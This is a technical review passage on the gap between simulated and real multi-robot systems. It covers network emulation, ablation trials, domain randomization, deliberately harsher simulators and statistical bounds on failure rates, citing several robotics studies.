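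Newer emulators add different kinds of detail. *ACHEM* (2026), developed for AERPAW, models both the direct radio wave and the one reflected from the ground, and its developers compared its LTE signal quality with that measured in field flights. *5G-NetBotSim* (2026) gives each robot simulated in Gazebo its own connection to working 5G network software. *Closed-Loop Sionna-Isaac Sim Co-Simulation Framework* (2026) traces individual radio paths through a model of the surroundings, so a robot that drives behind a shelf gets a weaker signal.

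More detailed network models run more slowly. Zhang and his colleagues found that one ns-3 process, running in step with a robot simulator, could keep up with only 48 robots. Their own model runs on a graphics processor and simulates the 5G traffic of about a million robots at 83 per cent of the speed of the robot simulator alone. Emulators that run real network software work in wall-clock time, so their delays, measured in simulated time, grow with the real-time factor, as computation times do.

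Emulators also need the right settings. With its default settings, Zhang and colleagues' model gave a median delay 76 per cent below that of ns-3 on an overloaded network. After they matched its rules to those of ns-3, the typical error was below 5 per cent. The tables that translate signal strength into packet errors also differed by 2.4 to 5.7 dB between two established simulators. With a path-loss exponent of 2.25, a link with a range of 100 metres in one would reach about 130 to 180 metres in the other.

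A team has to measure the exponent at the site, which it can do by flying two vehicles apart, recording the signal strength and fitting the exponent to the result. By the log-distance formula, each doubling of distance adds 6.8 dB of loss at an exponent of 2.25 and 8.1 dB at 2.7. Because that difference is only 1.3 dB, with fades of 30 dB the team needs many readings at each distance. It should also record how deep the fades are and how long they last.

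## How much each difference costs

When a program moves from simulation to vehicles, its processor, motors and radio all change at once. Comparing its performance in the two settings shows how large the gap is, but not how much each change contributes. To measure each contribution, a team can replace the simulated parts with physical ones one at a time and test the same program after each replacement.

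### Five robots at a narrow passage

Blumenkamp and colleagues did this with five DJI RoboMasters, small wheeled robots that can drive in any direction. The robots started in a cross formation on one side of a wall and had to drive through a narrow passage to new positions on the other side as quickly as possible, without colliding.

Each robot had its own goal and received its position from motion-capture cameras. It had no sensor to detect its teammates, so it depended on their messages. The policy was a graph neural network. At each step, a robot encoded its position, goal and predicted next position as a short list of numbers and broadcast the list. The receiver passed each neighbour's list through a neural network, added up the results and converted the sum into a velocity. If a neighbour's message was missing, the sum lacked one term, and the robot moved as if that neighbour were not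 there.

The team trained the policy in a synchronous simulator with instant messages. An episode succeeded if all five robots reached their goals without touching the wall or coming within 0.32 metres of each other. They also measured the time until the last robot arrived, but only in successful episodes, so a change that mainly causes collisions may barely affect that time.

Each condition had 192 episodes, made up of 16 layouts of starting points and goals, each repeated 12 times.

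| Condition | What it changes | Failures out of 192 | Success rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training simulator | Starting point for the comparison | 8 | 95.8% | 6.3 s |
| Central control | Real robots; one computer works out all five velocities together | 19 | 90.1% | 9.1 s |
| Separate processes | Five copies of the policy on that computer, each running on its own schedule | 27 | 85.9% | 9.1 s |
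| Onboard, router | Each copy runs on its robot's Raspberry Pi; messages pass through a Wi-Fi router | 78 | 59.4% | 9.8 s |
| Onboard, direct radio | Robots send messages straight to each other on a separate radio | 57 | 70.3% | 9.9 s |
| Direct radio, unlimited range | Robots use messages from all teammates, however far away | 64 | 66.7% | 9.6 s |
| Direct radio, noisy range | The cut-off distance varies at random around 2 metres | 72 | 62.5% | 10.7 s |

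### Where the lost time and the collisions came from

Real robots under central control took 2.8 seconds longer than simulated ones, which is most of the 3.6-second difference between the simulator and the direct-radio condition. Blumenkamp and his co-authors attribute the delay to the robots' dynamics, which the training simulator simplified. However, commands to the real robots also passed through ROS 2 and Wi-Fi. The published baseline comes from the training simulator, but the Cambridge software can also control simulated robots through ROS 2, and a run of that kind would have separated the software's effect from the vehicles'.

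Splitting the policy into five processes let the robots act asynchronously. There were eight more failures with this change, and the median time stayed the same. Chance could explain a difference this small, as could one awkward layout, which would add 12 failures if it failed in every repeat.

Most of the new failures (51) appeared when the policy moved onto the robots and the messages onto the router. This stage combined three changes. The policy ran on a Raspberry Pi, which is slower than a desktop computer, the messages crossed a radio link instead of staying inside one machine, and the position data from the cameras shared the same network.

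In the direct-radio condition, the robots kept the same processors, but their messages no longer competed with the position data, and there were 21 fewer failures. The router network therefore probably accounts for at least 21 of the 51. The other 30 could come from the onboard processors, the remaining radio delays and losses, or both.

Blumenkamp and colleagues blame late messages. They treat 50 ms as roughly the longest acceptable delay. In that time, two robots driving towards each other, each at its top speed of 1.5 metres per second, get 15 centimetres closer, almost half the distance at which the team counted a collision. When they ran the policy in simulation with delayed messages, longer delays cut the success rate significantly but had much less effect on completion time. This supports the view that slower motion increased completion time while late messages caused collisions. However,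 the paper gives no success rates for the delayed simulations, so the simulations cannot show how many of the 30 failures came from delay.

The team could help settle this by keeping the five processes on the desktop computer and delaying or dropping their messages as often as the radios did in the bench tests. If 30 more episodes failed, the radio would be enough to explain the loss. If only ten more failed, the onboard processors would probably have caused most of it.

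The effect of each stage also depends on the stages before it. A late message may make a real robot collide because it brakes slowly, while a simulated robot that brakes promptly avoids the collision. The Cambridge team introduced radio after real motion, so the failures at the radio stage include the combined effect of the two. If they had first added radio delays to simulated robots, radio would probably have accounted for fewer of the failures and motion for more, with the same total.

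The last two rows of the table show the effect of giving robots a wrong list of neighbours. The policy had trained with neighbours up to 2 metres away, so the software on each robot discarded messages from beyond that distance. Removing this limit gave the robots more information but led to seven more failures. The team expected performance to drop, because in training the robots were rarely all in range of each other at the passage. Varying the limit at random, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, led to 15 more failures than the fixed limit and added 0.8 seconds. Both effects are small enough to be partly chance, and much smaller than the effect of moving the policy onto the robots.

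### One Robotino and three

The passage requires each robot to know where its teammates are at that moment. In *A ROS 2-based Navigation and Simulation Stack for the Robotino*, Borse, Viehmann and colleagues (2024) tested a looser arrangement. Each Robotino, a wheeled robot for teaching and research, planned its own route with Nav2, the standard ROS 2 navigation software, and treated the others as moving obstacles.

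The team used a 6 by 12 metre field with box-shaped machines on it. They drew up five sets of random routes and drove each set five times, both in the Webots simulator and on the real field. Real runs took about 1 per cent longer in total than simulated ones with one robot, and about 16 per cent longer with three.

The 1 per cent figure understates the simulator's error. Borse and his co-authors calibrated the simulated speed by sending the same commands to both robots in an open field and matching their travel times. Errors in opposite directions also cancelled out. On one route the real robot averaged 47.1 seconds and the simulated one 43.1, while on another the real robot was faster, at 35.5 seconds against 37.9.

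With three robots, the real ones started recovery behaviours, which are routines for getting a stuck robot moving again, more often than the simulated ones. The team blames less precise position estimates. The simulated robots received their exact positions, while the real ones had to estimate theirs from their wheels, a motion sensor and laser scans. People had also placed the real obstacles by hand, and some were semi-transparent, which made the laser readings worse. The same problems barely affected the single real robot. A position error of a few centimetres does little harm on an empty floor, but it can stop two robots from passing each other beside a machine.

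The extra time also varied between sets of routes. In one set, the three real robots took 167 seconds in total and the simulated ones took 166. In another, the real robots took 157 seconds and the simulated ones took 135. Both sets had three robots, so how their routes crossed probably matters as well.

The warehouse trials by Rasda and colleagues also showed a gap only in larger teams. The warehouse floor and the Robotino field both stayed the same size as the teams grew, so crowding increased with the number of robots. Neither study shows what would happen if the floor grew in proportion to the team.

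Some robot teams lose little performance when they move from simulation to reality. *World-Task Factorization for Robot Learning* (2026) describes a task in which a quadrotor searches for and maps targets, and a ground robot fetches them. The researchers replaced the simulated drivers with real ones and retrained nothing. Two policies, trained in different ways, succeeded in all 16 real runs, even though the quadrotor's position estimate drifted and its lidar had a different range than in simulation. In a second task, in which robots had to operate pressure plates, the policies succeeded in seven of eight runs, and the one failure was of a kind that also occurred in simulation. A target's location stays correct for some time after the quadrotor reports it, so a late message has little effect, whereas a teammate's position in the Cambridge passage is out of date within a fraction of a second.

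These comparisons suggest that the gap is larger when vehicles must time their movements more closely around each other. None of them varies how close the timing must be while keeping the vehicles, space and software the same, so the evidence is indirect.

### A flock that changes state at a different setting

Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025), in *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*, flew ten drones outdoors near Bordeaux in April 2025 and ran the same ROS 2 controller in simulation. Each drone adjusts its course to the two neighbours that influence it most. The attraction gain sets how strongly it turns towards them, and the alignment gain sets how strongly it copies their direction.

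The team kept attraction fixed and raised the alignment gain step by step. At low gain the drones form a loose group that flies in all directions, and at high gain they all fly the same way. Polarization measures this agreement as the length of the drones' average direction vector. It equals 1 when all directions agree and is about 0.28 for ten drones with random directions. In the transition between the two states, polarization fluctuates strongly and the flock is most sensitive to disturbance.

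The transition occurred at alignment gains between 0.05 and 0.075 in simulation and between 0.1 and 0.2 in flight. Polarization in simulation levelled off at 0.1, so an engineer who chose that gain in the simulator to get a steadily aligned flock would have put the real flock at the edge of its least stable range. Doubling the simulated flock to 20 drones also roughly doubled the gain at the transition, so the simulator's error was at least as large as the effect of adding ten drones.

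The simulated drones followed a simple equation of motion:

*τ* d*x*/d*t* + *x* = *x*_d

Here *x* is the drone's position, *x*_d is its commanded position, and *τ* is a time constant, which the team fitted to recorded flights as 1.119 seconds. Under this equation, a drone covers 63 per cent of the distance to a new target in that time and never overshoots. Verdoucq and colleagues think this simplification most likely caused the shift in the transition. They attribute the greater noise in the flights to message delays, transmission errors and wind, which gusted up to 33 kilometres per hour. They did not add these effects to the simulator one at a time, so these attributions are their judgement.

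For technical reasons, the drones' controllers ran on the ground and sent commands through the control centre of a drone-show company. This resembles the Cambridge condition with separate processes on one computer. The flights included real motion, wind and a link to the ground, but not onboard processing or radio between drones, where the Cambridge robots lost the most.

Other results carried over better from simulation to flight. In both, the flock became more compact as the alignment gain rose to about 0.3. The smallest distance between drones was in the same range in both, although the flights were too noisy to confirm how it changed with the gain. When the team sent another drone towards the flock as an intruder, alignment dropped in both, but less in flight.

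### Trends, absolute values and rankings

A simulator can get the direction of an effect right but its size wrong. *On Transfer from Multiagent to Multi-Robot Systems*, by Sklar, Ozgelen and colleagues, reports this for three small tracked robots that visited points in a six-room arena. An auction assigned the points, and the same controller drove the real and simulated robots. The robots started either in one room or in different rooms, and had three or eight points to visit. When two robots came too close, both stopped and the one nearer its goal went first. The table gives averages over five runs.

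| Start and number of points | Total time, real | Total time, simulated | Near-collisions, real | Near-collisions, simulated | Waiting time, real | Waiting time, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same room, 3 | 90 s | 272 s | 8.2 | 10.2 | 19 s | 137 s |
| Same room, 8 | 168 s | 458 s | 8.2 | 11.8 | 24 s | 115 s |
| Different rooms, 3 | 59 s | 221 s | 2.6 | 3.8 | 9 s | 37 s |
| Different rooms, 8 | 75 s | 240 s | 1.8 | 2.2 | 9 s | 38 s |

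Total times were three to four times too long in simulation, mainly because the team had not calibrated the simulated speed, but the four conditions came out in the same order. The simulated number of near-collisions was also fairly close to the real one, probably because it depends mostly on where the robots' routes cross. Waiting time, which depends on how fast the other robot clears the way, was four to seven times too long.

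Calibrating the speed would correct errors of this kind, but even the direction of an effect can change. Abdalwhab, Beltrame and St-Onge (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory*, trained a policy for two robots that carry finished parts from machines to a drop-off area. The policy issued a new command 20 times a second in training, and the team then tested other rates in a simulator that included sensor noise and the real robots' speed limit.

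In simulation, sending commands more often made the robots travel less for each part they handled. In the harder of two layouts, the robots also delivered more parts, and they had no collisions at rates above 20 commands a second. On the real robots in the easier layout, deliveries rose as the rate went from 20 to 40 commands a second and fell at higher rates. Performance dropped sharply at 120 a second, the rate a designer relying on the simulator would have chosen, and a robot brushed against a box.

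Abdalwhab and colleagues point out that the robots' lidars deliver only 34 scans a second, so at higher rates the policy acts repeatedly on the same scan. This alone cannot explain the difference, because the simulator had the same scan rate. They also name delays in communication, position estimation and motor control, which the simulator left out or idealised. The team made only one real run at each rate in each layout, so the exact peak is uncertain.

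Simulation can also reverse the ranking of two strategies. Ellis, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing simulation and physical kilobots performance in two ant-inspired foraging behaviours*, compared two ways of finding food using Kilobots, robots 3.3 centimetres across. In one, a leader guides a follower to food, and in the other, a lone scout searches at random. In the largest arena, the physical pair took a median of 120 seconds and the physical scout took 157. In simulation, the pair took 317 seconds and the scout took 259.

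This reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. The code was not identical, since the simulated scout turned for 5 seconds at a time instead of 2.5 to avoid toppling over in corners. Neither ranking was statistically significant, with five runs per arena for the pair and 15 for the scout. Ellis and colleagues found significant differences after recombining the runs in 3,003 ways, but reusing the same runs adds no new evidence.

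A much larger comparison also casts doubt on rankings from simulation. In *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, Ligot and Birattari (2022) collected 1,021 control programs for swarms of e-pucks, small two-wheeled robots, along with their measured performance on the robots. They tested whether the simulator used to design the programs could pick the better of two. Over 43,520 pairs, it was right 47 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. The task is hard because many pairs performed almost equally well on the robots and most programs had only one real run. But even when the two programs came from different kinds of design method, and so usually differed more in real performance, the simulator was right only 51 per cent of the time.

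The gap between the predicted and real scores depended strongly on the kind of program. The typical error was about 28 per cent for programs that people had designed, about 32 per cent for programs that software had assembled from ready-made behaviours, and about five times the real score for neural networks that had evolved in the simulator. All three groups used the same simulator and type of robot, so the size of the gap depends on the program as well as on the simulator's accuracy.

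### Language models that write the code

These results matter for tools that use simulation to decide which code goes onto the robots. *GenSwarm* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that turns a task described in ordinary language, such as surrounding a moving target in an evenly spaced circle, into code for the robots. Language models list the constraints, design the functions each robot needs, and write and review the Python code. The code then runs in a simulator, where a model that interprets video checks the result and suggests corrections. The system then installs the code on all the robots over Wi-Fi. In a demonstration, writing the code took about six minutes and installing it took about two.

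The team tested ten tasks 100 times each, from the user's instruction to a simulated run, with OpenAI's model o1-mini. On average, 81 per cent of the trials passed, meaning that their measurements met fixed thresholds. In the circle task, for example, the robots' distances from the target had to differ from the desired radius of 1 by less than 0.1 on average. In a separate test on six tasks with GPT-4o, the success rate was 74 per cent with the video review and 71 per cent without it. Two earlier code-generation systems had success rates of 40 and 31 per cent on the same tasks.

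All these figures come from simulation. Ji and colleagues show the code working on real robots but give no success rate for them, so the size of the gap is unknown. More recent language models would probably raise the 81 per cent, but that would not show whether the code tolerates late or missing data. GenSwarm's robots receive information about their surroundings from motion-capture cameras through a central server, much as the Cambridge robots received their positions over Wi-Fi. A network delay that the simulator leaves out could therefore affect every robot at once.

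GenSwarm also writes a new program for each request. An error measured for one program may not apply to the next, and a team could not repeat the Cambridge trials, with 192 episodes per condition, for every program. GenSwarm's code is readable Python and might behave more like the hand-designed e-puck programs than the evolved networks, but the GenSwarm team did not test this. *Towards applied swarm robotics*, a review, recommends checking simulated results on real robots or at least in a second simulator, different from the one used for design. GenSwarm could run the check in a second simulator automatically before it installs the code.

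## Making the simulator harsher or more varied than reality

Engineers who know that a simulator differs from their vehicles can correct the simulator or prepare the program for the difference. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* sorts existing methods in this way, into those that reduce the gap and those that overcome it. The survey traces the gap to four sources:

- Dynamics: how bodies move, touch and slide.
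- Perception: what the sensors measure.
- Actuation: how motors and low-level controllers carry out commands.
- System design: everything else, including communication, safety stops and control rates.

Running the same software in simulation and on the vehicles and emulating the radio both reduce the system-design part of the gap. Retraining from asynchronous states, as the craft-robot team did, helps a policy overcome the remaining gap.

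The survey also distinguishes the reality gap, the difference between the simulator and reality, from the performance gap, the difference between a policy's scores in the two. The performance gap can be small even with a crude simulator if the policy does not rely on anything the simulator gets wrong.

### Matching the simulator to measurements

System identification means fitting a simulator's parameters to recordings of the real vehicle. Engineers record a vehicle's commands and motion, replay the commands in the simulator, and adjust the parameters until the simulated path matches the real one. The parameters can include latency and control rate as well as mass and friction. The flocking team found its drones' time constant this way. If the model leaves out an effect, engineers can train a neural network on the remaining errors and add its corrections to the simulator's output. The survey's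 example is the air forces on a fast quadrotor.

A model fitted to a recording describes the vehicle as it was that day, but motors weaken as the battery drains, and parts wear. Vehicles in a fleet differ slightly from one another, so a model fitted to their average may describe none of them well. Replaying one vehicle's commands also reveals little about coordination, because the commands are fixed in advance and a late message from a teammate cannot change them.

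### Training over many simulators

Domain randomization replaces the single best estimate with a range. For a team of vehicles that learn a policy, it works as follows:

1. The engineers choose which parameters to vary and how widely.
2. At the start of each training episode, the software draws a random value for every parameter.
3. The vehicles run the current policy in the resulting simulator and receive a score.
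4. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its average score over all the draws.

If *ξ* is one set of drawn values and *J*(*π*, *ξ*) is the score of policy *π* in a simulator with those values, the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average *J*(*π*, *ξ*) over *ξ*. The policy is never given the drawn values directly, so it has to work reasonably well for most of them. It should then also work on the real vehicles, which are treated as one more set of values.

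*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a drone-racing paper, varied thrust, drag and inertia by 10 per cent and mass by 5 per cent in either direction, and delayed the motor commands by up to 40 ms. These parameters all belong to a single drone, but others exist only between robots. *Rhythm* (2026) describes two humanoid robots that interact physically. In training, each received data about its partner 20 to 60 ms late, and the robots started up to 5 centimetres and 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) out of place.

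Engineers can vary the network too. *CALF* (Purves and Liò, 2026) puts a small program between the policy and its environment to delay or drop messages. Its model of ordinary Wi-Fi has an average delay of 30 ms, a standard deviation of 10 ms and 2 per cent loss. Policies trained without a network lost 40 to 80 per cent of their performance on realistic networks. Training with delay, jitter and loss made this gap about four times smaller for balancing a pole on a cart and three times smaller in a simple grid world. Jitter and loss did more harm than constant delay, probably because a policy can learn to look a fixed time ahead. These were single-agent tasks, and the model drops each message independently, so it leaves out the long outages that matter most to a team.

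The network model does not have to be detailed. *Learning To Communicate Over An Unknown Shared Network* (2025) randomizes a deliberately simple one instead of emulating a particular network.

Developers can also test hand-written programs, which don't learn, on the same random draws. A tool such as RSLCPP, which can hold messages back for a set time, could supply the delays.

### More vehicles, many more parameters

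Suppose each vehicle has *p* parameters and each link from one vehicle to another has *q*. A team of *n* vehicles then has *np* + *n*(*n* − 1)*q* parameters. With five per vehicle and three per link (delay, jitter and loss), three vehicles have 33 parameters and ten have 320, of which 270 belong to links.

A less obvious problem is that drawing all these values independently rarely makes conditions bad for the whole team at once. Suppose the simulator draws a loss rate between 0 and 20 per cent for each of the 90 links in a team of ten. The high and low values nearly cancel out, so the team's average loss lies between 8.8 and 11.2 per cent in about 95 per cent of episodes. Training then almost never includes a day when interference makes every link bad, although each link's range allows it. To cover that case, the simulator should first draw a value for the whole team and then vary it slightly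 from link to link. Floor grip should be drawn the same way, because a wet floor makes every vehicle slide.

### Why too much variation makes vehicles overcautious

Suppose a car follows another at 5 metres per second and learns of its braking after a delay. If the delay is at most 0.1 seconds, the car needs an extra half metre of following distance. If the training range extends to a full second, it needs an extra 5 metres. A policy that cannot detect the current delay will keep close to 5 extra metres at every delay, if collisions are penalized heavily enough. It will do the same on a real road where the delay is 0.05 seconds. In a team, the extra distance also makes other vehicles wait.

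A policy can avoid some of this caution if it can work out the conditions it faces. Abdalwhab and colleagues describe earlier work in which some policies received the current delays as input, and others received the execution time and the interval between samples. One of the second group transferred to a small physical race car. Developers can also choose the ranges more carefully. The survey describes methods that start with narrow ranges and widen them as the policy succeeds, and others that estimate the ranges from recorded real data.

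### Three cars in Duckietown

Candela, Parada and colleagues (2022), in *Transferring Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies for Autonomous Driving using Sim-to-Real*, compared three levels of randomization on physical cars in Duckietown, a testbed of small two-wheeled robots on a model road. Three robots drove round a track with three parked cars, choosing ten times a second whether to accelerate, brake, change lane or carry on. Motion-capture cameras supplied the positions.

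At each step, a car's reward was its speed in metres per second, minus 5 for a collision, 5 for leaving the track and 0.5 for changing lane. One step in collision therefore cancelled the reward from ten steps at the fastest car's top speed. The team trained one policy at each level.

| Parameter | None | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering factor | 1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Motor constant | 27 | 22 to 32 | 14 to 40 |
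| Gain (scales the motor commands) | 1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Trim (corrects left–right imbalance) | 0 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Steering error, normally distributed | 0 | spread 0.1 rad | spread 0.5 rad |

The team ran each policy 30 times in simulation and 30 times on the cars. The policy trained without randomization earned the highest reward in simulation and the lowest of the three on the cars. Medium randomization did best on the cars, with almost twice the reward of a conventional rule-based driver. High randomization produced the slowest driving, but also the fewest collisions and departures from the track. It was overcautious by the standard of this reward, but an engineer who cared mainly about collisions might have preferred it.

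None of the five parameters represents a delay or a lost message. Candela and colleagues list asynchronous steps among the causes of their gap, but they randomized only steering and motors. The medium policy's success suggests that training with unreliable steering also prepares a car for some other differences between simulation and reality. But they trained only one policy per level, so part of the difference between levels could be due to chance in training.

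A later abstract of the study, in Duckietown's *Sim2Real Transfer of Multi-Agent Policies for Self-Driving*, reports a 90 per cent reduction in the reality gap. If the gap is the difference between simulated and real reward, that overstates the benefit, because randomization also lowered the simulated reward, and a car that drives very slowly in both settings has almost no gap.

### Adding noise to the factory robots' simulator

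Abdalwhab and colleagues trained their two factory robots without sensor noise or delays, and treated delays as part of the gap that the policy would have to withstand. For the simulated tests of command rate, they added noise with standard deviations of 10 centimetres in position, 10 centimetres per second in speed and 1 centimetre in the lidar readings.

In the harder layout, this led to an average of 0.4 collisions per run at 10 commands a second, but the highest rate still did best in simulation, while the real robots did badly at that rate. One possible reason is that errors drawn anew for each command average out when commands come faster, whereas a late position report or an estimate that has drifted stays wrong for many commands in a row. The extra noise in the simulator could not make up for the missing delay.

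### Penalising what the simulators disagree about

Domain randomization optimizes an average over simulators, so a policy can satisfy a safety limit on average in simulation and break it on the robot. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can happen even when every simulator is close to reality. In a version of its example with round numbers, a robot chooses between a bold move and a cautious one, either of which may take it to a place that earns reward but counts as unsafe. In every simulator, the chance of reaching that place is 60 per cent for the bold move and 50 per cent for the cautious one, and the safety limit is 60 per cent. Training therefore picks the bold move. In reality the chances are 70 and 60 per cent, so only the cautious move is within the limit. Randomization cannot help here because all the simulators make the same error.

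SPiDR adds a penalty for uncertainty. The method assigns a cost to unsafe events and sets a budget *d* for the expected total, with later costs counting for less by a factor *γ* per step. The researchers prove that

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (*γL* / (1 − *γ*)) × average mismatch

The mismatch is the distance between the simulated and real predictions of the next state, and *L* limits how fast the expected future cost can change between neighbouring states. With *γ* = 0.99, the factor in front of *L* is 99, because a small error at each step affects all later steps. If the right-hand side stays within *d*, so does the real cost.

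Nobody can calculate the mismatch without real data, so SPiDR estimates it from simulators alone. At each step, it sends the same state and action to several randomized simulators and adds up the variance of their predictions. It then adds this sum, multiplied by a constant *λ*, to the cost. The policy learns to avoid situations in which the predictions diverge, such as when a legged robot is about to stumble.

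The team tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot. Ordinary domain randomization met the safety limit in simulation but clearly broke it on both robots, while SPiDR stayed within it. Widening the throttle range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not make ordinary randomization safe in a simulated version of the car task. Training with a safety budget of zero did not make it safe on the real car either.

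The guarantee depends on the penalty being at least as large as the effect of the real mismatch. The team proves that the variance is a good enough estimate, with high probability, if reality lies close to the average of the randomized simulators. Even then, the bound contains a term for error that the variance doesn't measure. If every simulator leaves out radio delay, their predictions won't vary because of it, so SPiDR would add no penalty for it. The guarantee also covers only expected cost, so an individual run may still end in a collision. The team suggests starting with a large *λ* and lowering it in tests on the real robot.

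The experiments used one robot at a time. With several vehicles, randomizing message delays should make the simulators' predictions differ most where timing matters, for example when two robots approach the same doorway. The penalty would then discourage such close encounters. Nobody has yet shown whether a team trained with this penalty can still do its work.

### A simulator worse than the robots

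*Simulate Less, Expect More* (Vega, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposes making the simulated robots less capable than the real ones in every respect. If the simulated swarm succeeds, the paper argues, the real one should too. The group, at George Mason University, tried this on milling, in which robots circle a common centre. Each robot senses only whether something is ahead, turns one way if there is and the other way if not, and sends no messages.

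The team first timed five Flockbots, robots 15 centimetres across, over a 2-metre track. Three of them reached 86 to 89 per cent of the commanded speed when it was 25 millimetres per second, and 97 per cent when it was 50. The team also mapped the region where the infrared sensor detected another robot at least 80 per cent of the time, and found false alarms in 5 to 8 per cent of readings. They then built a simple simulator with a wider spread of speeds and turning rates than they had measured, and a cruder sensor region.

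The noise has to be large enough to meet a containment condition:

*T*(*R*(*x*ᵢ(0), *t*)) ⊂ *R*(*z*ᵢ(0), *t*)

*R* is the set of positions and headings a robot can reach within time *t*. Real robot *i* starts in state *x*ᵢ(0), its simulated copy starts in *z*ᵢ(0), and *T* reduces the real robot's full state to the few quantities the simulator tracks. The simulated robot must be able to do everything the real one can. Suppose real robots travel at 86 to 97 per cent of a commanded 150 millimetres per second. After ten seconds of straight driving, they have covered 1.29 to 1.46 metres. Simulated robots whose speeds vary from 80 to 105 per cent of the command cover 1.2 to 1.58 metres, which includes the whole real range.

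With the simulator ready, the team varied the speed and turning rate of nine robots and charted the outcome of each combination. They call the chart a phase diagram, after the charts that show when water is ice, liquid or steam. Its regions were stable milling, semi-stable milling, dispersion, and collisions that stopped the group. The researchers judged by eye which region each run belonged to.

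Nine real Flockbots milled on the first attempt at the centre of the stable region, 0.15 metres per second and 0.75 radians per second. The team then compared the diagram with nine real trials at different settings. Five matched it, and in the other four the real robots milled more easily than the simulated ones.

Before the Flockbots, the group had tried two other kinds of robot, one lighter than air and one with poor sensors. Neither produced useful behaviour in the harsher simulator. Although a harsher simulator can show that a design is good enough, failure in it does not show that the real robots would fail, so the team's conclusion that these robots could never have worked is too strong. In four of the nine Flockbot trials, the real robots did better than the simulator predicted.

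### One robot's limits and the group's success

Containment applies to each robot separately. The claim that matters concerns the group:

*B*_real(*E*) ≥ *B*_sim(*E*)

*B* is the probability that the swarm eventually shows the desired behaviour under conditions *E*. Vega and colleagues "hope for" this relation, but it does not follow from containment.

Containment only concerns which motions are possible, but a success rate also depends on how likely they are. If the simulated swarm succeeds in 95 per cent of runs, the real robots might still behave like the other 5 per cent every time. For example, worn wheels could slow all nine robots together, which would almost never happen in a simulator that draws each speed independently. The group claim would follow if the swarm succeeded under every combination of motions and sensor readings the simulator allows, and if the real combinations were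 all among them, but simulation runs only sample these combinations.

Noise can also help a group. Suppose two identical robots meet in a corridor, stop, wait one second and try again. With perfect timing they block each other forever, but small random differences let one go first. A simulator with exaggerated timing noise would hide this deadlock, and more precise real robots could run into it. Vega and colleagues cite bumblebees, which keep their nest's temperature stable because individual bees start cooling or warming it at different temperatures. If differences between individuals steady a group, exaggerating them may make the simulated task easier.

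Better equipment can also hurt performance. In the Cambridge trials, failures were slightly more common without a limit on communication range, though perhaps by chance.

In the 1990s, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested in *Noise and The Reality Gap* whether treating noise carefully could make evolved robot controllers transfer to reality. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* reviews this and other studies and reports that a closer match to real conditions worked better. Evolution and training can exploit whatever noise the simulator contains, so exaggerating noise is riskier for evolved or trained controllers than for a fixed rule with two adjustable settings, like the milling controller.

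### How to check the group claim

The easiest check is to vary the noise in the simulator. The team starts at the measured level and increases each kind of noise in steps, first separately and then together, recording how often the swarm succeeds. If the success rate only falls, the harsher simulator is probably a cautious guide for this behaviour. If it rises anywhere, the extra noise is helping the swarm, and success under exaggerated noise is weak evidence that quieter robots will succeed.

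The sweep can't test for effects that the simulator lacks, so the team also needs recordings of several real robots running together. It can compare the distances between them, or the order in which they pass a point, with the range seen in simulation. If real robots repeatedly come closer together than any simulated pair, the simulator is not harsher than reality in this important respect, even if each robot individually meets the containment condition.

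The claim still needs to be tested by running the real swarm at settings where the simulated one reliably succeeds, since only a failure there would contradict it. At most five of the nine Flockbot trials were at such settings, because in the other four the simulated robots had done worse. Five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 45 per cent. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the real swarm fails less than 5 per cent of the time would take 59 successes in a row. Those trials would cover only nine robots running this rule, and Vega and colleagues note that changing a single parameter can move the swarm into a different region of the diagram.

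## Bounding the gap with numbers

A fleet that succeeds in every trial may still fail later, but engineers can calculate an upper limit on its failure rate from the number of trials. They can also measure how far each vehicle strays from its model, then use that error to bound the loss in performance or to decide how much extra distance to keep between vehicles.

### What a series of successes shows

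Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of its runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the true failure rate were higher than this, a failure-free series would occur less than one time in twenty.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
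|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

For about 30 runs or more, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of runs. CyPhyHouse's hundred or so failure-free runs are therefore consistent with up to about three failures a day in a fleet that does the task 100 times a day. To show that failures occur in fewer than one run in 10,000, a team would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. At 90 seconds per run, the time four CyPhyHouse vehicles took, those runs would take about a month of non-stop driving.

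The runs are independent if the result of one gives no information about the result of the next. Repeating a layout makes the runs dependent. Suppose a team runs 16 layouts 12 times each, as the Cambridge group did at the narrow passage, and sees no failures. Treating the 192 runs as independent gives a bound of 1.6 per cent. If the layout alone decides the outcome, the team has only 16 independent results, and the bound is 17 per cent. A draining battery or a radio channel that stays busy all afternoon also makes runs dependent.

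The bound applies to the mix of layouts, floors, vehicles and radio traffic that the team tested, so that mix must also stay the same during and after the trials. If the team changes the program after run 60, only the later runs count. The team should also fix the number of runs in advance. If it restarts the count after every failure without changing anything, it will eventually see 59 successes in a row, even with vehicles that fail one run in twenty.

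### Simulated runs with an allowance for the gap

A simulator can easily supply 30,000 runs. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2024) calculates bounds from rollouts, which are individual runs of a simulator with random elements. If *k* of *n* rollouts fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is the highest rate that would still give at least a 5 per cent chance of *k* or fewer failures. One failure in 100 rollouts gives a bound of 4.7 per cent, and no failures in 100 gives the 3 per cent in the table.

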